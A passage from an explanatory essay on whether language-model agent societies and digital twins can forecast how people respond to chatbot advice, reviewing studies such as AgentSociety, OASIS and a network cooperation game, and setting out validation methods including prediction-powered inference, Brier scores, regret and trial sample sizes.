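Each of 100 people watched a replay of an agent's life and ranked several sets of answers to interview questions by how believable they were. They found the agents' answers more believable than those of paid workers asked to play the same characters. As with the simulators trained to sound human, these rankings don't show that the agents act as real people would. The researchers also noticed that the agents were too polite and cooperative, and advised designers never to use them as a substitute for real people's input.

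### Bigger societies, limited checks

Newer platforms are far larger. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulates more than 10,000 people in a city with streets, employers and prices. Each agent has a fixed profile and a changing record of needs, money and mood. When an agent gets hungry, it plans to eat and makes a trip, and the result of the trip changes its memory and mood.

The language model makes only some of these decisions. It chooses the type of place to visit, such as a café, but an older formula from transport research, the gravity model, chooses which one. The probability that a person at i goes to place j is

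Pᵢⱼ = (Sⱼ / Dᵢⱼ^β) / Σₖ (Sₖ / Dᵢₖ^β)

where S is how attractive a place is, D is its distance and β is how strongly distance puts people off. If β is 2 and two equally attractive cafés are 1 km and 2 km away, the person goes to the nearer one 80% of the time. If the simulated traffic looks realistic, this formula may deserve much of the credit. The agents also interact with one another less than the platform's total of 5 million interactions suggests. Of an agent's 492 interactions on a typical day, 466 look up information about the city and 9 are messages to other agents.

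Piao and colleagues compared two of their experiments with real events. One simulated 1,000 residents of Columbia, South Carolina, during Hurricane Dorian. The agents' daily trips fell and recovered over nine days roughly as in real mobility data, with some differences at the height of the storm. But the agents received weather updates, so any simulation in which people stay at home during a hurricane would produce a similar curve. In the other experiment, giving each agent $1,000 a month raised spending and reduced depression, as in a real trial in Texas. The researchers compared only the direction of these effects, which is easy to guess.

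The experiment closest to mass advice did not compare its results with data from real people. Six research teams used messages, posters and announcements to persuade 200 simulated residents of Beijing to travel by low-carbon transport. All six campaigns made the residents' attitudes greener and cut their travel emissions the next day, and the campaigns that changed attitudes more also tended to cut emissions more. Li and Ji's climate study found that models tie actions too closely to beliefs, so the simulation may have produced this link between attitudes and emissions even if real campaigns would not.

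For a more demanding comparison, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used their platform *OASIS*, which imitates X and Reddit with up to a million agents. A recommendation system chooses which posts each agent sees, and the agent can then like, repost, comment or do nothing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the platform saves computing power by keeping only some agents active and calling a language model for only some actions.

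The researchers recreated the spread of 198 real posts, each among 100 to 700 users. The simulation was typically off by about 30%. It got the number of people who took part about right on average, but its chains of reposts were too short. These results are reasonable evidence about groups of a few hundred people. The researchers also ran the simulation with a million agents, which took a week on 24 powerful graphics processors, but they had no human data to compare it with.

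In the Reddit simulation, the researchers started some comments with one like or one dislike. Agents and people reacted similarly to an initial like. After an initial dislike, people tended to offset it with likes, while agents were more likely to add more dislikes. If such agents discussed a piece of advice, one early complaint could put off many more of them than it would real people.

### The right total from the wrong individuals

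*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulated group with a real one at several levels. It uses an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played a cooperation game on a network. In every round, each player chooses green (cooperate) or brown (defect), and the choice applies to all of the player's neighbours. For each neighbour who chooses green, a green player earns 7 units and a brown player earns 10. Nobody earns anything from a neighbour who chooses brown. A player therefore never earns less by choosing brown, but if everyone chooses it, everyone earns nothing.

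One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. Each network also had a version in which the neighbours changed every round. The simulated players received the same information as the people had, first the rules and then their neighbours' previous choices and earnings. The researchers called the options green and brown partly so that the models would not recognise a famous game.

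The nine models the researchers first tried on the grid cooperated at very different rates, so the choice of model can decide the result. They used Meta's Llama 4 for the rest of the study because it came closest to people, which makes its match with the human average less impressive.

Llama 4 reproduced the general course of the experiment, in which cooperation fell early and then levelled off. As in the human data, the shape of the fixed network made little difference. The simulated averages differed from the human ones by 4 to 9 percentage points. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of how often individual players cooperated.

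| Network | Average cooperation, people | Average cooperation, simulation | Spread, people | Spread, simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 points | 14.8 points |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 points | 8.9 points |

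In three of the four cases, the simulated players were much too alike. The real groups included people who cooperated often and others who hardly ever did, while most simulated players stayed close to the average. The simulated players varied more on the uneven network, perhaps because a player with 2 neighbours is in a different situation from one with 16. Giving the models different personas or varying the randomness of their answers did not change the overall pattern.

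The simulated players also reacted to one another differently from people. In the human experiment, players' chance of cooperating depended on their own last move and on how many neighbours had just cooperated. On the grid with fixed neighbours, the simulated players' chance of cooperating again after cooperating differed from the human figure by an average of 39 percentage points. After defecting, they responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the simulated players with ones who chose at random cut the 39-point error to 25 points, but the reactions still didn't match those of people.

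Matching the total can be enough for a forecast if nothing changes. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues agree, but warn that it is not enough to predict how people respond to an intervention. Suppose 100 people receive some advice and 20 follow it whatever others do. Each of the other 80 will follow it once a certain number of people already have. In reality, that number ranges from 21 to 60, with two people at each value. In the simulation, it is 40 for all 80 people. Both populations stay at 20 followers, so the simulation appears completely accurate.

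Now someone rewords the advice, and the new version directly persuades 10 of the 80. The simulated total rises to 30 and stops there. In the real population, 30 followers are enough to bring in more people, who bring in others, until all 100 follow the advice. The simulation had the right total before the rewording and nearly the right average threshold, but it lacked the people who start the chain because they are easily persuaded by others.

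Getting people's reactions wrong causes similar errors. If every 10 new followers attract 5 more, who attract 2 or 3 more, and so on, 10 extra followers eventually become 20. If new followers put others off at the same rate, the 10 become about 7. A simulation that gets the direction of this reaction wrong will predict that a campaign will fade when it would spread, or the reverse.

### Fitting a simulated population to past policies

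One way to improve a simulated population is to adjust it until it matches how people responded to earlier policies, then test it on a later period. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, did this with COVID-19 restrictions in the United Arab Emirates. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ten personas with different nationalities, jobs and attitudes to risk. For each date, they also gave it a score from 0 to 100 for how strict the rules were, and the model estimated how likely each persona was to do activities such as going to work or visiting a park.

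The researchers averaged the ten answers and converted the average into a prediction:

predicted change in visits = α × (average probability) + β

They chose a separate α and β for each of six types of place to fit the predictions to Google's records of people's movements from April 2020 to March 2021. They then tested the system on dates from October 2021 onwards. For comparison, they trained a model using gradient boosting, a standard machine-learning method, on the same kind of policy information.

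| Type of place | Error of gradient boosting | Error of simulated population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Public transport stations | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 25.8 |

The simulated population's average error was 20.7% lower than gradient boosting's, but its error was higher for three of the six types of place. The overall gain comes entirely from workplaces, where gradient boosting did so badly that something may have gone wrong with it. Without workplaces, the simulated population's average error is 29.4, which is 18% higher than gradient boosting's 24.9.

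Koaik and colleagues suggest that a language model helps when people make a deliberate decision in response to a rule, and that ordinary statistics work better for routines. This is plausible and would be encouraging for predicting the effects of advice, but the test used only ten personas and ten dates. They also list a simpler baseline, which predicts that tomorrow will be like today, but don't report how well it did. That baseline could have been hard to beat, because people's movements often change little from one day to the next.

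Testing on a later period prevents leakage only into α and β, because Gemini was trained after the pandemic and each prompt included the date. The personas also never interact, so the system could learn from past data how many people tend to avoid a road, but it can't predict that new advice will cause a jam on another road.

### An old problem with agent-based models

Social scientists built artificial societies long before language models existed. In an agent-based model, simple simulated people follow programmed rules, and the researcher observes the patterns that result. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) traces the method to Thomas Schelling's models of segregation in the early 1970s. Interest stalled after 2010, partly because critics found the agents too simple and partly because the models had so many adjustable assumptions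 that they could fit almost any data.

Language models make the agents less simple, but Larooij and Törnberg argue that these models make the second problem worse. Nobody can read the rules inside a language model, its answers vary from run to run, and leakage is a risk. Because the simulations are expensive, most studies run them only once.

The two researchers reviewed 35 studies of interacting language-model agents. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour looked believable or resembled a known social pattern, and some used another language model as the judge. Comparisons with real data also often tested the wrong thing. To predict how a new ranking algorithm would change a social network, the agents must react to posts at the right times and in the right ways, but several studies checked whether the agents' posts read like real ones.

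Larooij and Törnberg titled the journal version of their paper *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, and others have since written about the problem. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, warns that people may start using untested simulators for high-stakes decisions.

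Defenders reply that a simulation can usefully help researchers explore what might happen, even if it doesn't forecast accurately. Qu's *No Humans Were Harmed in the Making of This Paper*, a prize-winning MIT student essay, recommends simulations for preliminary trials and for experiments that would be unethical or impractical with people, such as halving the number of work visas. Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues (2025) have worries but also see productive uses in *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers*, a paper for agent-based modellers.

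Older agent-based models often served as thought experiments. Schelling's model shows how a simple process can produce segregation, though it doesn't describe any real city. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that language models can be used the same way, because a thought experiment explains something only if people can follow what produced the result. The side-road example uses two formulas that anyone can check. Simulating a thousand drivers with a language model might produce the same jam without making its cause any clearer.

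Agent societies could still help a developer find problems that nobody had thought to write a formula for, such as drivers warning one another off a route or parents working together to get round a school admissions system. The developer could then investigate each problem with real data. Finding no problem in the simulation is much weaker evidence than finding one, because the simulation may leave out the people who would cause problems.

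Language models can share the same faults, which weakens Qu's suggestion to run a simulation on several models and treat agreement between them as a sign that the result is very likely valid. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with Alibaba's Qwen3, the simulated players were again too similar to one another.

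## How a simulator of advice could be validated

To show that a simulator can forecast the consequences of advice, researchers would have to test it on new advice, new people and later outcomes. They would also have to record its predictions before the outcomes occur and show that those predictions beat simple rules. No study described so far meets all of these conditions. The frozen Senate forecast was recorded before the election, but it predicted votes rather than the consequences of advice, and it did slightly worse than the polls.

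### What a simulator has to beat

The advice in the test has to be new because developers want forecasts for advice that nobody has tried. The people have to be new because a simulator tuned on one group may have learned that group's habits. A fair test also needs a rule that someone could use without a simulator:

| Forecast | Simple rule to beat |
| --- | --- |
| How many people follow the advice | Average uptake of earlier advice |
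| Who follows it | What each person says they intend to do |
| Effect on a later outcome | No effect, or the average effect in earlier trials |
| Which advice works best | The advice people get now |
| Who comes to harm | Known risk factors, such as a past illness |

Asking a language model directly for the average effect, as Vivalt did, is another rule worth including.

It can be very hard for a simulator to predict decisions better than a simple rule does. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Two groups named a provisional amount, discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another participant, and then made a binding decision. The reported statistics imply that the provisional amount accounted for about 69% of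 the variation in final donations within these groups. If a simulator ignored the advice and just repeated the provisional amount, its predictions would correlate with the final decisions at about 0.83.

### The base-rate trap

In the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of the people who got personal advice said they had followed it. Predicting that everyone follows the advice would therefore be right for 75.6% of them, but it would identify none of those who didn't. A simulator that labels a random 75.6% of people as followers gets the total exactly right, but on average it is right about only 63.1% of individuals (0.756² + 0.244²).

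The percentage correct can also miss a simulator's ability to distinguish people who are more likely to follow advice from those who are less likely. Suppose half of the people have an 86% chance of following the advice and the other half a 65.2% chance, which averages 75.6%. A simulator that gave each person the right chance would still predict that everyone follows the advice, because both chances are above 50%, so it would score the same as a simulator that gave everyone a 75.6% chance.

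A better measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a person will follow the advice and what happened, counted as 1 if they followed it and 0 if they did not.

| Prediction | Individuals correct | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random 75.6% follow | 63.1% | 0.369 |
| Everyone certainly follows | 75.6% | 0.244 |
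| Everyone has a 75.6% chance | 75.6% | 0.184 |
| Half have an 86% chance, half 65.2% | 75.6% | 0.174 |

A simulator should beat the third row, because that row requires only the average uptake of similar advice. The fourth row improves on it by just 6%, so a test must include many people to detect even useful knowledge about individuals.

A simulator can also be right about most people and still miss the difference between two kinds of advice. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. A simulator that predicts everyone will follow the advice would be right about most people in both groups, but it would predict no difference between them.

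### Correcting predictions with a human sample

Researchers can use a flawed simulator safely if they also measure some real people. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and in its simplest form it corrects the simulator's predictions by their average error on those people. Suppose a clinic gives all its patients the same advice and has a digital twin of each one. The twins of 10,000 patients predict that 85% will follow it. The clinic also checks another 400 randomly chosen patients and finds that 75% followed the advice, while their twins had predicted 86%. The twins' prediction was 11 points too high for these patients, so the clinic subtracts that from 85% and estimates that 74% of the 10,000 followed the advice.

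In symbols, Y is what a person did and Ŷ what the twin predicted. With N patients who have only predictions and n patients who have both, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ Ŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − Ŷⱼ)

The first term is the average prediction, and the second is the average correction. If the twins are too optimistic, they are too optimistic by about the same amount in both groups, so the error cancels. The correction works however inaccurate the twins are, provided the 400 patients are a random sample of the same population and nobody used their results to train the simulator. If the clinic checks only patients who answer the phone, and those patients are more likely to follow advice, the corrected figure will be too high.

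The correction removes bias, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. To see when it does, give the predictions a weight λ between 0 and 1, so that λŶ replaces Ŷ in the formula. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's outcomes, s that of the predictions, and ρ the correlation between the two. The variance of the estimate is

λ²s²/N + (σ² − 2λρσs + λ²s²)/n

With a very large number of twins, the first term disappears. The weight that makes the rest as small as possible is λ = ρσ/s, which leaves

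σ²(1 − ρ²)/n

Using the 400 people alone would give a variance of σ²/n. The twins can therefore reduce the variance by at most a fraction ρ², the squared correlation. At the correlation of about 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found, the reduction is 4%, so 1,000 people with twins give the same precision as about 1,042 people without them. If there are only as many extra twins as people, the reduction halves to 2%.

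Giving weak predictions full weight (λ = 1) increases the variance. If predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with the outcomes and vary as much as the outcomes do, the variance is at least 1.6 times as large as it would be without twins.

Asking the real person a question can reduce the variance far more than a twin does. By the same calculation, the provisional donations in the lottery experiment would reduce it by about 69%. That case is unusually favourable because people named the amount only minutes before deciding, but an ordinary measurement taken before the advice will still often reduce the variance more than a twin.

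Practical gains have been modest. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) simulated answers to one question about diet and two about economics and politics. On average, estimates from four kinds of simulation were off by 35–86%, while a crude guess that used no language model was off by 24%. Correcting the estimates with 100 real answers brought all the average errors below 5.5%. But the 100 answers alone would also have given an unbiased estimate, and adding the simulations improved precision by no more than surveying 14 more people would have. Krsteski and colleagues also found that a developer with a fixed number of human answers should use most of them for correction and few for fine-tuning.

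*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from a much larger study of moral dilemmas. Adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones helped no more than adding 1,275 human decisions would have.

The method also works for treatment effects. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) analyses randomised trials in which researchers have predictions for everyone but measure the outcome for only some. It derives estimates of the average effect that stay unbiased even in small samples, and provides software for dividing a budget between generating predictions and measuring people's outcomes. For treatment effects, however, how much the predictions help depends on their correlation with outcomes among people who received the same advice, which is usually lower than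 the correlation across everyone in the trial.

### Can twins replace a tenth of the sample?

Wang and colleagues asked whether digital twins could rescue a study that had recruited only 90% of the people it needed. If n is the number recruited and N₀ the number planned, the twins have to satisfy

(1 − ρ²)/n ≤ 1/N₀

or ρ² ≥ 1 − n/N₀. At 90%, that means a correlation of at least 0.316. The best of their twelve behavioural tasks reached 0.260, so even an unlimited supply of twins could have replaced only about 7% of the people. The researchers hid a tenth of the real answers 500 times for each task, and the twins never made up the loss.

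In a smaller design with 128 planned participants, the twins for the best task appeared strong enough in 17.8% of the repetitions. This was probably luck, because a correlation estimated from 114 people is often too high. In those repetitions the variance fell by only 2.9%, but making up for the missing people required a drop of about 11%.

Wang and colleagues also studied how far American Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, a subject on which personal information should help more. Using 500 human answers to correct GPT-5.4's bias cut its average error from 26.5 points to 3.7. But adding the predictions could reduce variance by at most 6.9% for any model, and when the researchers had to estimate the weight λ from limited human data, it often made the results less precise.

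A corrected estimate can make a poor simulator look accurate. Llama 3.1 8B, the worst model in this test, hardly distinguished between respondents (a correlation of 0.017), but correction cut its error from 75.5 points to 6.6. Nearly all of the corrected estimate's accuracy came from the human answers, so a company that reports accurate results from a "calibrated" simulator should also report how accurate the human sample was by itself.

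Those errors were also measured against the study that supplied the corrections. The researchers applied the corrections to simulated twins of a second group of people, but those people had never answered these questions, so nobody knows whether the corrections were right for them. A correction learned from one clinic's patients may also fail at another clinic.

Human answers can improve predictions about individuals too. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, asked a model each question several times and trained a separate program to predict the person's answer from all the replies. This reduced the error by 24% on the Twin-2K-500 data. Like SYN-DIGITS, the method needs real answers to learn from. Some of the improvement may come from removing errors that all the twins share, which would not help identify who will follow advice.

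### Judging a simulator by its choices

A developer who uses a simulator to choose between pieces of advice needs it to choose well, and the simulator with the smallest errors may not be the one that does. In the back-pain example, exercises improved the average person's pain by 0.38 points and a daily walk by 0.50. Compare two imaginary simulators:

| | Exercises | Walk | Average error | Choice | Regret |
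| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real improvement | 0.38 | 0.50 | | Walk | |
| Simulator A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.085 | Exercises | 0.12 |
| Simulator B | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Walk | 0 |

Regret is the real value of the best option minus the real value of the option chosen. Simulator B's errors are more than three times as large, but they are the same for both options, so it still ranks the better option first.

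Amad and van der Schaar (2026), in *DT²*, build this idea into training. Their digital twins are models of physical and medical systems, such as a patient's blood sugar, and don't imitate anyone's answers. They prove that if a twin can't represent the real system exactly, then training it only to minimise prediction error will make it rank some set of options wrongly for some goal. Their alternative is to minimise

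(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × ranking error

λ sets how much the ranking counts. The true ranking is usually unknown, so the method estimates it from records of earlier actions and results. In six simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, the method reduced average regret by 54% but increased prediction error by 17%.

The training method was also tested on a mathematical model of cancer treatment. With five treatment plans, regret fell from 59.6 to 27.0, while prediction error rose by about 2%. With 11 plans that the twins had not seen in training, regret fell from 95.9 to 49.3, though the results varied a lot between runs. Because the patients were simulated with equations, these results are evidence for the training method but not for its use in medicine.

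Researchers could score an advice simulator by regret without changing how they train it. The options should include giving no advice, and each option's value should account for costs and harms. Otherwise a simulator could get a perfect score by recommending the clinic's phone calls, which brought in the most patients but cost more than they were worth.

### Choosing the prompt after seeing the answer

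Anyone who builds a simulator has to choose a model, a persona format, the wording of the question and the amount of randomness. In a 2025 blog post, Jessica Hullman points out that simulations offer many more such choices than human replications do, because researchers often have to adjust the procedure to get stable results. Suppose each version of a prompt has a 10% chance of landing close to the human result by luck. If the results are independent, a researcher who tries 20 versions has an 88% chance of finding at least one match (1 − 0.9²⁰).

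Researchers can fix this by choosing the prompt on one set of results and testing it on another, as Manning and Horton did with their games. Hullman and colleagues add that, because those games were a random sample, the result holds even if the model has memorised some of them. For advice, researchers could list every combination of problem, recommended act and wording that interests them, then randomly draw some for tuning and others for testing. Wang and colleagues note that people whose answers helped to choose the prompt count towards the human data the simulator requires.

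The test set should include advice that has no effect, because a test limited to successful interventions would not reveal false positives. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of 156 psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, the simulations also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

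Leakage is harder to rule out when the human results already exist. Researchers can compare the model's accuracy on studies published before and after its training ended, ask it to recite the study, or change a detail that should reverse the finding and see whether the prediction changes. A model that passes all three checks may still have learned the result from a summary or an early draft. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend using only models with published training data for results older than the model. The simulator must also be unable to search the web.

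Such tests are rare. Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 studies, and only one compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human predictions of the same results.

### A validation trial

Suppose a health service wants to know whether a simulator can predict what happens when a chatbot advises people with back pain. Researchers would pick several pieces of advice at random from their list, then randomly assign each participant to receive one of them or to have an ordinary conversation without advice. The group without advice would show how much back pain improves on its own.

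The researchers would deposit the simulator's predictions with an independent organisation, together with the exact model, prompts and code. Ideally, they would do this once before the conversations and again afterwards, with new predictions made from the finished transcripts before anyone has acted. The first set would test every step of the simulation, including how people describe their pain to the chatbot, while the second would test only the steps after the conversation. If the second set is much more accurate, the simulated conversations are the weak point.

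Next, the researchers would record what people do. An exercise app or motion sensor can show whether someone exercised each day, and clinic records can show whether they made an appointment. Recording behaviour for a few weeks before the advice would identify people who were already exercising.

The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues shows why people's opinions of advice are a poor substitute for data on what they do after receiving it. Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than a human adviser, by about 0.9 standard deviations. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. A simulator that predicted the ratings perfectly could have badly overestimated the chatbot's effect on donations. The advice may still have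 had an effect, since the data are compatible with a chatbot lowering donations by as much as £10 or raising them by about £1.

Follow-up should last for months. The UK trial stopped after two to three weeks, which is long enough to see whether someone starts exercising but not whether they keep it up or whether their back improves.

To find the number of people needed in each group, let d be the difference in average outcomes that the trial should be able to detect, in standard deviations. The usual formula is

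n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from allowing a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table also uses the equivalent formula for percentages.

| Difference to detect | People per group |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 standard deviations | About 390 |
| 0.05 standard deviations | About 6,300 |
| Uptake of 77.7% instead of 73.6% | About 1,700 |
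| Harm to 2% of people instead of 1% | About 2,300 |
| Harm to 7% of people instead of 6% | About 9,500 |

The effects of two pieces of advice could realistically differ by only a small amount. If one gets 20 more people in 100 to act than the other, and acting improves the outcome by 0.25 standard deviations, the average difference is 0.05 standard deviations. Personal information improved well-being by about the same amount in the UK trial.

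The number of people needed to test a simulator depends on how far its prediction is from the simple rule's. If the simulator predicts a difference of 0.25 and the average of earlier trials is 0.05, the gap is 0.2, so a trial with about 390 people per group can show which is closer. A fairly small trial can therefore expose a simulator that exaggerates fivefold, but showing that a simulator is right to predict 0.05 rather than zero takes about 6,300 people per group.

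Measuring the outcome before giving the advice can reduce the sample needed. If this measurement correlates at 0.7 with the later outcome, adjusting for it roughly halves the sample, from 6,300 to about 3,200 people per group. Adjusting for twins' predictions that correlate at 0.2 with the outcome would reduce the sample by only about 250 people per group. But researchers also have to recruit extra people to replace those who drop out. The UK trial kept about 95% of its participants, but a six-month trial would probably lose more.

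The researchers should name the subgroups and harms in advance, along with the simulator's prediction for each. Otherwise they could search through dozens of groups until they found one the simulator happened to get right. For back pain, the harms might include a large increase in pain, an emergency visit, or stopping a prescribed treatment.

Even a large trial can give little information about very rare harms. If nobody in a group of n people comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or roughly 5%. With 390 people that is 1 in 130, and with 6,300 it is 1 in 2,100. At a rate of 1 in 2,100, a chatbot with a hundred million users could harm tens of thousands of them.

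### Advice that nobody can test

Researchers can't give people dangerous advice to see how many follow it. Luettgau and colleagues call it "ethically very challenging" to deliberately vary the severity of people's problems or the stakes of the advice. Removing their filter on harmful replies would have provided little data anyway, since only about 60 people in a group of 6,300 would have seen such a reply.

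Other kinds of evidence can test parts of the chain from advice to consequences. A trial can compare a chatbot people already use with a safer version, so that nobody gets worse advice than they would have anyway. In a game with small payments, researchers can give bad recommendations that cost players only pennies. They can also show participants a dangerous reply to an imagined medical case, ask what they would do, and explain the error immediately. Doctors can then estimate the effect of acting on the advice.

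Results from these studies may not apply to dangerous advice in real life, because people may be more careful with their own health than with small sums of money or an imaginary patient, and the users who receive such advice may differ from trial volunteers. Researchers could check whether the simulator's errors grow as the stakes rise within the range that is safe to test. If they do, its forecasts for dangerous advice deserve little trust, and those forecasts are extrapolations even if the errors don't grow.

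### When the model changes

A validation applies to a particular model with a particular prompt, and replacing either can change the results, even when the new model is better in general. In Wang and colleagues' partisan test, newer models came closer to the human averages in all three model families, though not all of them were better at telling respondents apart. Describing each person with a background summary instead of a short list of facts brought GPT-5.4 closer to the human results but raised Qwen3.8's error from 20.5 points to 29.2.

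Developers who want a stable simulator could use an open model and keep a copy, since the provider of a commercial model can alter or withdraw it. They could also keep some trial results secret and use them to test each new version. Such tests work only until the results become public or enter a model's training data.

The advice chatbot will also change, and its users may trust it more or less as they gain experience. Even a simulator that never changes will therefore need occasional new tests on people. Prediction-powered inference handles these changes better than a one-off validation, because each new human sample corrects the estimates of whichever simulator is in use.

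### Exploration or evidence

Anthis and colleagues argue that researchers can already use simulations cautiously for pilot studies and other exploratory work, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. They identify five obstacles to wider use: too little diversity, bias about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-looking answers produced in non-human ways, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. They consider all five tractable, partly because most studies have tried only a few of the available ways to improve accuracy.

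Hullman and colleagues also accept simulations for exploration, but they object to the common practice of showing that simulated people match real ones in one setting and then using the simulations as evidence about people in another. Better accuracy doesn't fully answer this objection, because even a few errors can bias a result if they are unevenly distributed.

Suppose 70% of people follow advice A and 70% follow advice B, and a simulator correctly predicts what 90% of the individuals in each group do. In group A, all its errors are people it wrongly expects to follow the advice, while in group B, all are people it wrongly expects not to. It then predicts uptake of 80% for A and 60% for B, a difference of 20 percentage points where none exists. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how the errors relate to the advice, which requires the human data that the simulation was supposed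 to replace.

Using a simulator to choose which messages to test also has drawbacks. Suppose 10 of 100 possible messages work. If a simulator flags 81% of those that work and 83% of those that don't, as in the worst case among the 156 experiments, it flags about 83 messages, of which 8 work, which is no better than choosing messages at random. Ranking messages by predicted effect may do much better, as the survey experiments suggest, but the developer will rarely test the messages at the bottom of the list. If the simulator undervalues automatic transfers or questions about missing symptoms, the developer will drop good ideas without testing them.

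Hullman and colleagues' standard suits a scientist who wants to establish a fact about people. It may be too strict for a developer who must choose between two pieces of advice next week and can't run a trial. The developer could reasonably use a simulator with a good record on randomly chosen advice of the same kind, just as people use weather forecasts without proof that tomorrow's will be right. But a good record on advice about sleep and exercise would be little help in deciding what to tell someone who wants to stop taking their medication.
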